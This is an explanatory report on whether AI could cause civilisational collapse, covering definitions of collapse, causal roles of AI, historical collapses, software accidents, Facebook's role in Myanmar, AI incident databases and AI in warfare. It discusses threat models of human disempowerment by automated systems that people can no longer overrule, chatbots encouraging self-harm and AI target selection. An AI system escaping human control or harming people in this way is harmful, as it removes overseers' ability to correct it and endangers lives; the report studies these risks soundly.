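# Could AI Cause Civilisational Collapse? The Possible Routes and the Evidence

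## What civilisational collapse means, and what it would be for AI to cause it

Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of population, political order or social complexity over a wide area. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one through deliberate misuse, accidents, or slow damage to the institutions that keep a modern society running. There is no recorded case of an AI system causing large-scale loss of population, so the case for the risk must rest on other, mostly indirect evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as a collapse and what counts as AI causing one. Public debate tends to group mass death, fallen states, extinction and loss of human control together, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), although these outcomes have different causes and differ in what survives them.

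### Definitions of collapse

A widely known definition of collapse, from the geographer Jared Diamond's 2005 book *Collapse*, is a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time. The destruction of one city would not qualify because the area is too small. Nor would an epidemic from which a country recovers within a few years, however many people it kills, because the effects don't last long enough. The definition contains no numbers, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

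Tainter (1988), an archaeologist, defines collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* as a political process, a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The definition leaves out population. "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he regards as a failed attempt to build an empire. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and he calls slower or milder losses weakness and decline. The signs of collapse he lists include smaller differences in social rank, less specialisation in work, weaker central control, less trade, less flow of information between a centre and its outlying regions, and a smaller territory under one government.

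One objection to this kind of definition is that some losses of complexity are welcome. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century would count as a collapse, though most people would celebrate it. They propose instead that a society collapses when it loses, in a way that is hard to reverse, the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, such as water, food and security. Their example is the end of the classic Maya period, between about 900 and 1000 CE. Scholars agree that the class of divine kings largely disappeared, but still dispute whether Maya society collapsed. On the basic-needs test, the fall in the cities' population would point to collapse if it was caused by starvation, disease and war, but to adaptation if people moved away for better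 opportunities.

The definition chosen changes what AI would have to do to cause a collapse. If a famine killed half of a continent's people while its governments held together, Diamond's definition would cover it and Tainter's might not. If large states broke up into small self-governing districts whose people ate as well as before, that would be a collapse under Tainter's definition but not under Steel and colleagues'. Diamond's broader wording suits the AI question best, because the proposed routes include both mass death and the breakdown of order, but anyone who uses it has to say which of the two they mean. Sienicki and Sienicki, who define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain today's global civilisation, also decline to set a threshold. They argue that an assessment must name the functions at stake, measure their loss and state what would count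 as restoring them.

### Outcomes near collapse

State failure is narrower than civilisational collapse because it can be confined to one country. A state has failed when its government can no longer make and enforce rules, collect taxes or hold a monopoly on force, as in Somalia from about 1990 to 2004. The political scientists Daniel Lambach, Eva Johais and Markus Bayer counted 17 such cases between 1960 and 2007, so state failure is fairly common.

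Human extinction, the death of every human being, is at the other end of the scale. A war that killed billions but left scattered survivors would not count. Killing everyone would be much harder than killing billions, because human populations live far apart and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose examples include a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe, but collapse counts only if recovery is impossible. Evidence that a collapse was severe or lasted for centuries does not show that recovery is impossible.

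Disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, and it can happen without any fall in population. For example, a world could be prosperous while automated systems set economic and military policy and no human institution could still overrule or replace them. Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment as long as people have a practical way to take those decisions back.

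Official definitions of AI harm include events far less severe than any of these outcomes. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. The disruption can be brief and local. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), a statute on developers of the most advanced models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

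### Four ways for AI to be a cause

An automated system is a machine that acts without a human decision at each step. AI systems are one kind, but some automated systems contain no AI, such as a relay that cuts the current when a power line overloads.

An AI system could play four roles in a collapse. It is a tool when a person chooses the harm and uses the system to carry it out. It is a contributing cause when it makes the outcome more likely or worse alongside other causes of similar or greater weight. It is the main cause when its behaviour accounts for more of the outcome than anything else does. It is the initiator when the sequence begins with something the system did that nobody had ordered. A system can be the initiator without being the main cause, as when it sets off a small emergency that incompetent officials turn into a disaster, and it can also be the main cause of a disaster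 that people began. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly divide the risks into AI-driven, AI-enabled and "sociotechnical", where sociotechnical risks arise from interactions between people, institutions and machines. They warn that these categories overlap.

Three questions help tell the roles apart. Would the collapse have happened without the AI system? Did a human intend the harm? Could another tool have done the same?

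In an invented case, three neighbouring countries let one AI system balance supply and demand on their shared electricity grid. One winter evening the system disconnects several major lines for no good reason, and the load shifts to other lines, which also fail. The outage wrecks large transformers that take a year to replace. Water pumps, cold stores and payment systems stop. Farmers miss the spring sowing because they lack fuel and fertiliser, and nearby countries ban grain exports. By the next winter, large numbers of people are starving.

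The AI system was a but-for cause of the blackout, meaning that the blackout would not have happened that evening without it. The famine is harder to attribute because it also depended on the lack of spare transformers, the empty grain stores and the export bans. If the famine would not have happened without them, each of these is also a but-for cause of the deaths. An event can therefore have many but-for causes, and the test does not show which is the main one. The test can also miss a real cause. If an ice storm would have brought down the same lines an hour later, the famine would have happened even without the AI system, so the system would not count as a but-for cause of the famine even though it did in fact start it.

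The answer also depends on what would have run the grid instead. Bales argues that AI makes accidents worse only if it causes more accidental harm than the systems it replaces. He describes two ways this could happen. Operators might adopt an AI system because it is cheaper than people, even though it makes more mistakes. Or the system might make fewer but larger mistakes, because a complex network that can fail as a whole depends on it. The invented grid could fit the second pattern, with fewer small outages for years and then an enormous one.

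Nobody in the story intended anyone to starve. If a hostile government had used an AI system to find a flaw in the grid's software and attack it, people would have made the decision, with the AI system as their tool. Even then, the attackers may have intended only part of the harm, such as a one-night blackout. Legislators have faced the same difficulty. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on a New York bill, quotes a clause on harm inflicted by someone other than the developer. The clause attributes that harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

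An estimate of AI risk measures the danger that AI adds, so it depends on whether another tool could have done the same. A badly set relay could have cut one of the lines, but it could hardly have cut all of them at once in three countries. If another tool could have done the same, the AI system would still have caused the event, but AI would have added little to the danger. California's statute includes a version of this test. It excludes risks from information that a model gives out if the public can get substantially the same information from a source other than such a model.

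Small changes to the story move the AI system from one role to another.

| What happened on the grid | Without the AI system? | Human intent to harm? | Another tool? | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile government used an AI system to find and exploit a software flaw | Perhaps later, at greater cost | Yes | Yes, a team of skilled hackers | Tool of a human decision |
| A storm felled the lines, and a poor AI forecast had left too little power in reserve | A smaller blackout | No | Yes, an older forecasting program | Contributing cause |
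| A technician's error tripped one line, and the AI system responded by shutting down the rest | One town in the dark for an hour | No | Unlikely | Main cause of the blackout |
| The AI system cut healthy lines with no fault present | No blackout that evening | No | Only in part | Initiator |

Whether an AI system caused a collapse depends as much on how causation is worded as on the facts. Perset and Aranda count any event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and by that wording the AI system in the original story caused the famine. California's phrase, "materially contribute", is stricter but would probably still cover the blackout. Engineers, economists and historians could dispute for years whether the AI system was the main cause of the famine, since the export bans may have killed more people than the blackout did.

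### The causal chain

Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps an argument for AI catastrophe has to specify. A hazardous process involving AI begins, it has consequential effects in the real world, and these spread on a large scale. People fail to intervene effectively, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and efforts to preserve or restore what remains also fail. In the invented grid example, the hazardous process is the faulty control of the lines, the real-world effect is the blackout, and the effects spread through water, payments and farming. Steps can happen at the same time or be absent, and some harms may have no single starting point, as when many small disruptions weaken a society over years.

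The original version of the chain ends in an existential outcome, so the failure to recover has to be permanent. Collapse requires only that people go without what they lost for an extended time, and they or their grandchildren may still rebuild.

Each step needs its own evidence, because certainty about one leaves the others as doubtful as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a hazardous process has begun and that each of the five later steps has an even chance of happening once the step before it has happened. The probability that all five happen is then about 3 per cent. If an experiment proved that such a process always has serious real-world effects, one of the five steps would be certain, but the probability of the whole sequence would rise only to about 6 per cent.

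The same arithmetic can also understate the risk, because the steps are not independent and one failure can make several of them more likely. Electricity supports communications, and communications support logistics, finance and emergency services, so a blackout that cuts off telephones both spreads the damage and slows repairs. Once the harm has spread that far, the chance that intervention fails may be well above 50%. Several pathways may also lead to collapse, so a total estimate has to include all of them, and showing that an essential step in one pathway cannot happen rules out only that pathway.

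For the existential version Sienicki and Sienicki write the accounting as an identity:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that involves AI, E is a permanent outcome (extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent disempowerment), and Q is the probability of avoiding every such outcome once C has happened. The last term covers permanent outcomes without a preceding catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula. It separates the claim that AI could cause an enormous disaster from the claim that humanity could not recover from it, which people easily confuse.

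The steps nearest to collapse have the least direct evidence, partly because, as Bales noted in 2025, the concern is mostly about AI systems of the coming years or decades. Laboratory tests can show that an AI system behaves dangerously under certain conditions, which is evidence about the start of the chain. On later steps, Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 study in which Buldyrev and colleagues modelled networks that depend on one another. They found that failures can cascade through such networks, leaving the coupled system more fragile than its parts. This supports the possibility of large-scale spread, but it does not establish that any actual grid has the dependencies in the model or that its operators could not stop a cascade.

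Researchers look to the past by studying societies that collapsed, wars fought with machines, and what the absence of earlier cases can prove. To assess what has not yet happened, they write scenarios, study how smaller harms might add up, test current AI systems and collect forecasts.

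## What has destroyed societies so far, and what machines have done

The record of harm by automated systems is much shorter than historians' long record of societal collapse, and no known collapse was caused by an autonomous machine. The closest claimed exception is the role of Facebook's ranking algorithms in the mass killing of Rohingya people in Myanmar in 2017.

### Databases of states that ended

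Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) tries to find patterns in five thousand years of collapse. It studies large hierarchical states, which Kemp calls Goliaths, and draws on two databases. For the first, the Seshat Global History Databank, researchers answered hundreds of questions about past societies, such as how many levels of administration a state had, and asked specialists to check the answers. The second, the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), lists when states began and ended.

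*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties in 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp and a collaborator define a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources by coercion and impose rules on the people of a bounded territory. They merged older surveys of empires with entries from a four-volume encyclopedia of empires, a project on states since 1815 and the Seshat databank, then added 22 states, mostly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. They left out 30 polities because experts disagree about their dates or about whether they were states. These include some of the most famous cases in the literature on collapse, such as the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island).

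An end date in MOROS can mark a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or a change in the form of government, as when the Roman Republic became an empire, rather than a collapse. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, warns users of the dataset about this. It also offers a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years, but a peaceful annexation would still count as an end. Dividing 440 states by 5,000 years gives roughly one ending every eleven years. That is at best a rate of political change, and nobody can yet calculate a rate of collapse from the data.

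The dates are more useful for studying how long states last. Samuel Arbesman had earlier analysed 42 ancient empires and found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues, covered hundreds of premodern states and found instead that the risk of ending rose steeply over about the first two centuries and then levelled off. If that is right, many states weakened from within before anything struck them, although the dates alone do not show why.

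### Recurring causes and the dispute over them

The 2024 version of MOROS does not code causes, so claims about why states fell rest on historians' reading of individual cases. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2026), reviewing *Goliath's Curse* for *Foreign Affairs*, lists the common factors in Kemp's account as territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental degradation and poor leadership. Kemp particularly stresses inequality. He argues that elites capture the state and take a growing share of its wealth, which erodes public support and leaves the state less able to withstand a drought or an invasion.

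Kemp's theory covers many societies for which the evidence is thin. Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that he acknowledges 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Rulers left inscriptions and palaces, while most farmers left little, so the end of a dynasty is much easier to see than what happened to its subjects.

Other scholars object to any explanation that rests on one cause. Tainter argued in 1988 that drought, invasion or the loss of a resource cannot explain a collapse by itself, because complex societies exist partly to deal with such problems and often survive them. Scholars also have to explain why a particular society failed to cope on that occasion. He thought that each further layer of administration takes more resources and achieves less, until people gain little by maintaining it. Critics can fairly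 call that a single-cause theory too. The archaeologist Eric Cline argues that drought, earthquakes, migration, war and the loss of trade made one another worse and together ended the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean. Kemp's dataset dates that collapse to 1177 BCE, although it took decades.

### How many people past collapses killed

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and 60 per cent of the population in about five years. The historian Ole Benedictow argued for the higher figure in 2004, which would mean about 50 million deaths among 80 million people. Few places registered deaths, so historians work from tax rolls, rents and church records, which survive only for some regions. In 2022, Izdebski and colleagues instead used ancient pollen from 19 present-day countries to see where fields had gone back to forest. They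 found heavy losses in some regions and continued growth in others, including much of central and eastern Europe, which counts against applying one high death rate to the whole continent. The Black Death comes close to a collapse under Diamond's definition but not under Tainter's, because most European governments survived.

After 1492, societies in the Americas suffered mass deaths and lost their political order. In 2019, Koch and colleagues combined regional estimates and put the 1492 population at about 60 million, with a likely range of 45 to 78 million. They calculated that about 55 million people had died by 1600, roughly a tenth of the world's population at the time. Smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe caused most of the deaths, and war, enslavement and famine made the epidemics deadlier. The largest uncertainty is the starting population, which twentieth-century estimates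 put anywhere from about 8 million to more than 100 million.

The numbers for the Classic Maya are weaker still. Canuto and colleagues used airborne laser mapping in 2018 to count buildings hidden under forest, and estimated that 7 to 11 million people lived in the central lowlands between 650 and 800 CE. Diamond put the later population loss at 90 to 99 per cent. Neither figure is a death toll, because an abandoned house does not show whether its owners died or left.

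### Technology in past collapses

Technology contributed to several of these disasters. Ships probably carried the plague from the Black Sea to Sicily, and ocean-going ships brought Europeans and their diseases to the Americas. Steel weapons and horses helped the Spanish defeat the Aztec and Inca states, although the Spanish also relied on many local allies.

At Angkor, the capital of the Khmer empire in what is now Cambodia, the technology itself may have failed. Over several centuries its people had built a network of canals, embankments and reservoirs that stored water and carried off floods. In a 2018 model by Penny and colleagues, a large flood widened some channels, which then took more of the water. The damage spread, much as an electrical blackout does, until the network broke into pieces. In 2019, however, Penny and colleagues reported that sediment from the city's moats showed people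 leaving the centre gradually, beginning decades before the usual date for Angkor's fall. Neglect by a shrinking population may therefore have been one reason the waterworks failed.

In each of these cases people made the decisions, whether they were steering ships, using weapons or maintaining canals. Nearly all the states in MOROS ended before anyone had built a machine that could automate such decisions. More recent failures, such as the break-up of the Soviet Union and the loss of central government in Somalia, have political and economic explanations, and automated systems play no part in any established account of either.

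### Accidents with automated systems

The best-documented civilian accidents involve simple software. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six cancer patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within seconds. One part of the program missed the correction, so the machine fired a beam at the strength meant for producing X-rays, without the metal target that should have stood between the beam and the patient.

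The older Therac-20 had related software problems but injured nobody, because it had separate hardware that blocked an unsafe beam. The manufacturer left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis ignored programming errors and, without justification, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After the first overdose in Tyler, the company told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and it overdosed another patient four days later. The Tyler deaths required both the software error and the decision to remove the hardware protection. Leveson and Turner warn that it is "usually a serious mistake" to attribute an accident to a single cause.

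Leveson and Turner observe that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors, because most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements. In those cases, the program does what its designers specified, but in a situation they did not foresee. Both the flash crash of 2010 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit that description.

On 6 May 2010 a trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the US stock market. According to the US regulators' report, as summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more sales. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. CNNMoney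 (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and that about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Euromoney reported in *Securities trading* that some traders did not accept this account. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day by placing orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The selling program may have been only a contributing cause. The episode is still good evidence that automated systems can trigger one another faster than people can respond, and evidence that a simple safeguard can end such a spiral.

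The 737 MAX crashes killed far more people than the Therac-25. The aircraft's flight-control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It followed a fixed rule and was not AI in the usual sense. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On 29 October 2018 that sensor was faulty on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

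The Lion Air aircraft had flown the day before with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS had activated then too. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the control that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. This detail comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, who blame Boeing's design assumptions, its lack of openness and weak oversight by the US aviation regulator rather than a single failure. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

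Neither crash would have happened without MCAS, which directly caused the dives. Nobody intended the deaths. The earlier flight shows that the same fault was survivable if someone knew how to intervene.

### Facebook and the killings in Myanmar

Facebook's ranking system is the only case here that clearly involved AI and the only one linked to mass killing. The system used machine learning to predict which posts a user would react to, comment on or share, and put those posts near the top. Many people in Myanmar reached the internet mainly through Facebook. For years, monks, politicians and ordinary users posted claims that the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, were dangerous foreigners. In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson in Rakhine State. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, a United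 Nations fact-finding mission called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

Investigators agree that Facebook spread hatred of the Rohingya but not on how much difference its algorithms made. The UN mission called the platform a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and asked for an independent study of how far posts on Facebook had led to violence. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that the ranking algorithms had actively promoted content that incited violence. Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, but that admission concerns its failure to remove posts, not the effect of ranking.

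The killings could very possibly have happened without the algorithms. The army had driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, long before Facebook existed. Deadly riots broke out in Rakhine in 2012, when only a small minority of the country was online. But the 2017 campaign was larger and more violent, and ranking may have contributed by increasing public support for it or bringing more civilians into the attacks.

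Human intent is much clearer, because soldiers and their commanders chose to kill. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that the army had assigned as many as 700 people to a covert operation that spread propaganda through Facebook pages run under false identities. To that extent, the army was using the platform as a tool. The engineers who designed the ranking system had no such aim. They had set it to increase engagement, and hateful posts got a lot of engagement.

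Radio could have done some of what Facebook did in Myanmar. Before and during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a radio station broadcast calls to kill Tutsi. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the signal with villages where hills blocked it, and estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the violence. Radio evidently could have this effect without choosing a different message for each listener. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for Facebook in Myanmar. On present evidence, Facebook's ranking system contributed to the violence there, but we don't know how much. Calling it the main cause would require showing that the army would have held back without it.

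### What AI incident databases count

Two public databases try to collect such cases systematically, and both depend mainly on news reports. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database on the model of aviation, where reporting accidents helped make flying safer (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Volunteers send in articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, an old one or none. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the database. It also found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so the contents depend heavily on what a small group happens to read.

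The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automated system. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that concern AI into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where it plausibly could have) and unrelated news. Another model writes a title and summary and checks whether the event is already in the monitor. The OECD does not independently verify the reports. The monitor is likely to record an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

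The entries on the 737 MAX show how much depends on these procedures. The AI Incident Database's *Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)* treats the Lion Air crash as one incident with 189 deaths. It lists the Ethiopian crash under that incident as an unreviewed "variant" and notes that it is unclear whether MCAS used machine learning. The OECD monitor has at least two entries, both from 2020, and each covers both crashes. One, from February, is about allegations that Boeing employees misled regulators. The other, *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), is about the tests that regulators demanded before the aircraft could fly again. Its machine-written explanation classes MCAS as AI because the system "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", which is also true of simple devices such as thermostats.

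A rising count of reported incidents can mean that reporters have become more interested in AI, that more people use it, or that each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for conversations in which US users sought support over suicide or self-harm. They estimated from company figures and surveys that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell as a share of the total from about 60 per cent to a third. They assumed that users of every chatbot behave like users of ChatGPT, and have only medium confidence in the result.

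The databases could not have shown this. The OECD monitor produced 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles. Counts can be too high for events that attract attention and far too low for harm that happens in private.

A harm enters either database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims is the most likely to be recorded, while slow harm spread over many people is the least likely, particularly in poor or remote places. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points out that the judgement of individual submitters and reviewers adds further bias. In its tally of the AI Incident Database, Tesla and Facebook are the companies that most often deployed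 the systems involved, with about 6 per cent of incidents each, but journalists also watch both companies closely. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can fall while the harm itself grows.

Despite these weaknesses, both databases would have recorded a sudden accident that killed a million people, so the absence of any such entry is more reliable than their totals. They could easily have missed a gradual weakening of institutions, which also matters for the question of collapse.

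### The difference in scale

The table compares the deaths in each event with a tenth of humanity, which is now roughly 800 million people. The figure for Myanmar covers all the killings, because nobody knows what share to attribute to Facebook.

| Event | Estimated deaths | 800 million is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 overdoses, 1985–87 | At least 3 | Up to about 270 million |
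| Flash crash, 2010 | None known | Not applicable |
| Lion Air flight 610, 2018 | 189 | 4.2 million |
| Both 737 MAX crashes | 346 | 2.3 million |
| Killings in Myanmar, 2017 | About 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Black Death in Europe | 25 to 50 million | 16 to 32 |
| The Americas, 1492–1600 | About 55 million | 15 |

If Facebook's share of the deaths in Myanmar were a tenth, as Yanagizawa-Drott estimated for radio in Rwanda, it would account for about 1,000 deaths. A tenth of the people alive today is about 800 million, or 800,000 times as many. Facebook's true share could be much smaller or larger, but even the whole death toll in Myanmar is far below 800 million. Past epidemics came much closer to killing a tenth of humanity, and the one in the Americas did kill about a tenth of the people then alive worldwide.

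Part of the difference is that a pathogen copies itself in every new victim, whereas the faulty machines harmed only the people who depended on them. People could also stop the machines. The Therac-25's manufacturer recalled it, the exchange paused trading, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, though they had let it fly for more than four months after the first. Facebook was slower still in Myanmar, removing the army chief's account in August 2018, a year after the killings began.

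## Wars fought with machines, and when a war would count as a collapse caused by them

Armies have deliberately killed far more people with machines than have died in accidents involving faulty software. In Ukraine, drones cause most of the casualties on both sides. Whether the machines count as the cause depends on who decided to go to war, who chose the targets and which decisions were automated, not just on the number of deaths.

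### Drones and target selection in recent wars

Russia's government chose to invade Ukraine in February 2022. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told *The New York Times* in March 2025 that drones inflicted about 70 per cent of all Russian and Ukrainian casualties. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in January 2026 that as many as 325,000 Russian and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died. Applying Kostenko's percentage to those deaths would overstate the number killed by drones, because his figure includes the wounded and artillery did most of the killing in the first two years.

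Pilots still choose most of the targets. They watch the drone's camera feed and steer the drone into a vehicle, a trench or a person. Some drones carry software that takes over for the final approach once the pilot has marked a target, so the drone can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such software raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, only about 10,000 had AI guidance, though the share has probably grown since. Having a person choose the target does not always protect civilians. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, although the cameras let pilots see whom they were attacking.

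In Gaza, software was used at an earlier stage, to help draw up lists of targets. Israel went to war there after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. By the end of November 2025 the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that scored residents of Gaza on how closely their data resembled those of known militants. The officers said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. They said an officer approved each target, sometimes after about 20 seconds spent mainly on checking that the person was male, although the army knew that roughly one in ten was a mistake. Commanders decided how many civilians a strike could kill. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database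 for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined every target independently. If the officers are right, human approval was close to a formality, but there is no public count of how many of the dead were on Lavender's lists.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. *The Washington Post* reported in March that Maven, which by then included Anthropic's language model Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, said people made the final decision on what to strike. On the first day a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. *The New York Times*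 reported that the early findings of a US inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence about the site. Outdated intelligence can just as easily lead to errors without such a program, but a faster process leaves less time to catch them.

The best-known claim that a machine chose its own human targets comes from Libya. The commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli in April 2019, and Turkey sent drones to the government defending the city. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that government forces had hunted Haftar's retreating troops with drones and autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target, and wrote that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link. It did not clearly state that any had attacked this way, and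 it reported no deaths from them. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, read the panel as suggesting fully autonomous use, which is more than its wording establishes. If they are right, the machine chose which soldiers to attack, within an area and a kind of target set by commanders.

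Weapons that can engage targets without a human operator are older than the Libyan case. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 such systems deployed, and dozens of navies have long used automatic guns against incoming missiles.

### Whether machines caused these deaths

People chose all four wars. In Ukraine and Iran they also approved the targets, so the machines were tools of a human decision. Lavender may have been more than a tool and helped cause particular deaths, if officers approved names that they would never have found themselves or would have rejected after a proper check. But Israeli leaders still decided to fight the war, and commanders decided how many bystanders could die.

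Mass killing does not need advanced machines. In Rwanda in 1994, people armed mostly with machetes, clubs and guns killed at least 500,000 others in about 100 days. Even losses on the scale of the Second World War could count as a collapse only if they lasted. That war killed at least 70 million people, about 3 per cent of humanity. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million, roughly one in seven of its people, but its state survived. Germany and Japan lost their governments and many of their cities, yet by the mid-1950s the West German and Japanese economies had both passed their pre-war output.

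One could reply that even when humans give the orders, many victims would have lived if machines had not made killing so fast, so plentiful and so politically easy. There is some evidence for this. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas a newer system had produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. An air force that runs out of targets may stop bombing, and software that keeps finding new ones removes that limit. But an air force without such software might also bomb less selectively, as British and American bombers did over German and Japanese cities, and kill more people. Nobody can say how many deaths in Gaza depended on the software unless they know what commanders would have done without it.

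Drones could make small clashes more common but less likely to grow into large wars. In survey experiments published in 2015, James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans more willing to support the use of force when drones did the fighting than when ground troops did. Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may therefore start more wars. But losing a machine also gives a government less reason to retaliate. When Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In wargames Erik Lin-Greenberg reported in 2022, players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

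The reply is probably right about some deaths, but it does not turn these wars into disasters caused by AI, because those deaths would not have happened without the order to attack either. To connect the extra deaths to a collapse, someone would also have to show that a society could have withstood the war if it had been fought without the machines, but not with them.

Much larger numbers of autonomous weapons might change this. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, has argued that small killer drones could cost as little as $100 each. If half of them killed their targets and delivery doubled the price, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compare this with an estimated $18 million to $53 million for one North Korean nuclear warhead, and conclude that swarms offer states little they do not already have. They also doubt that factories could build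 enough drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The forecast was probably about larger aircraft, but Ukraine's 2 million drones in a single year make it a poor guide to how many drones factories can build.

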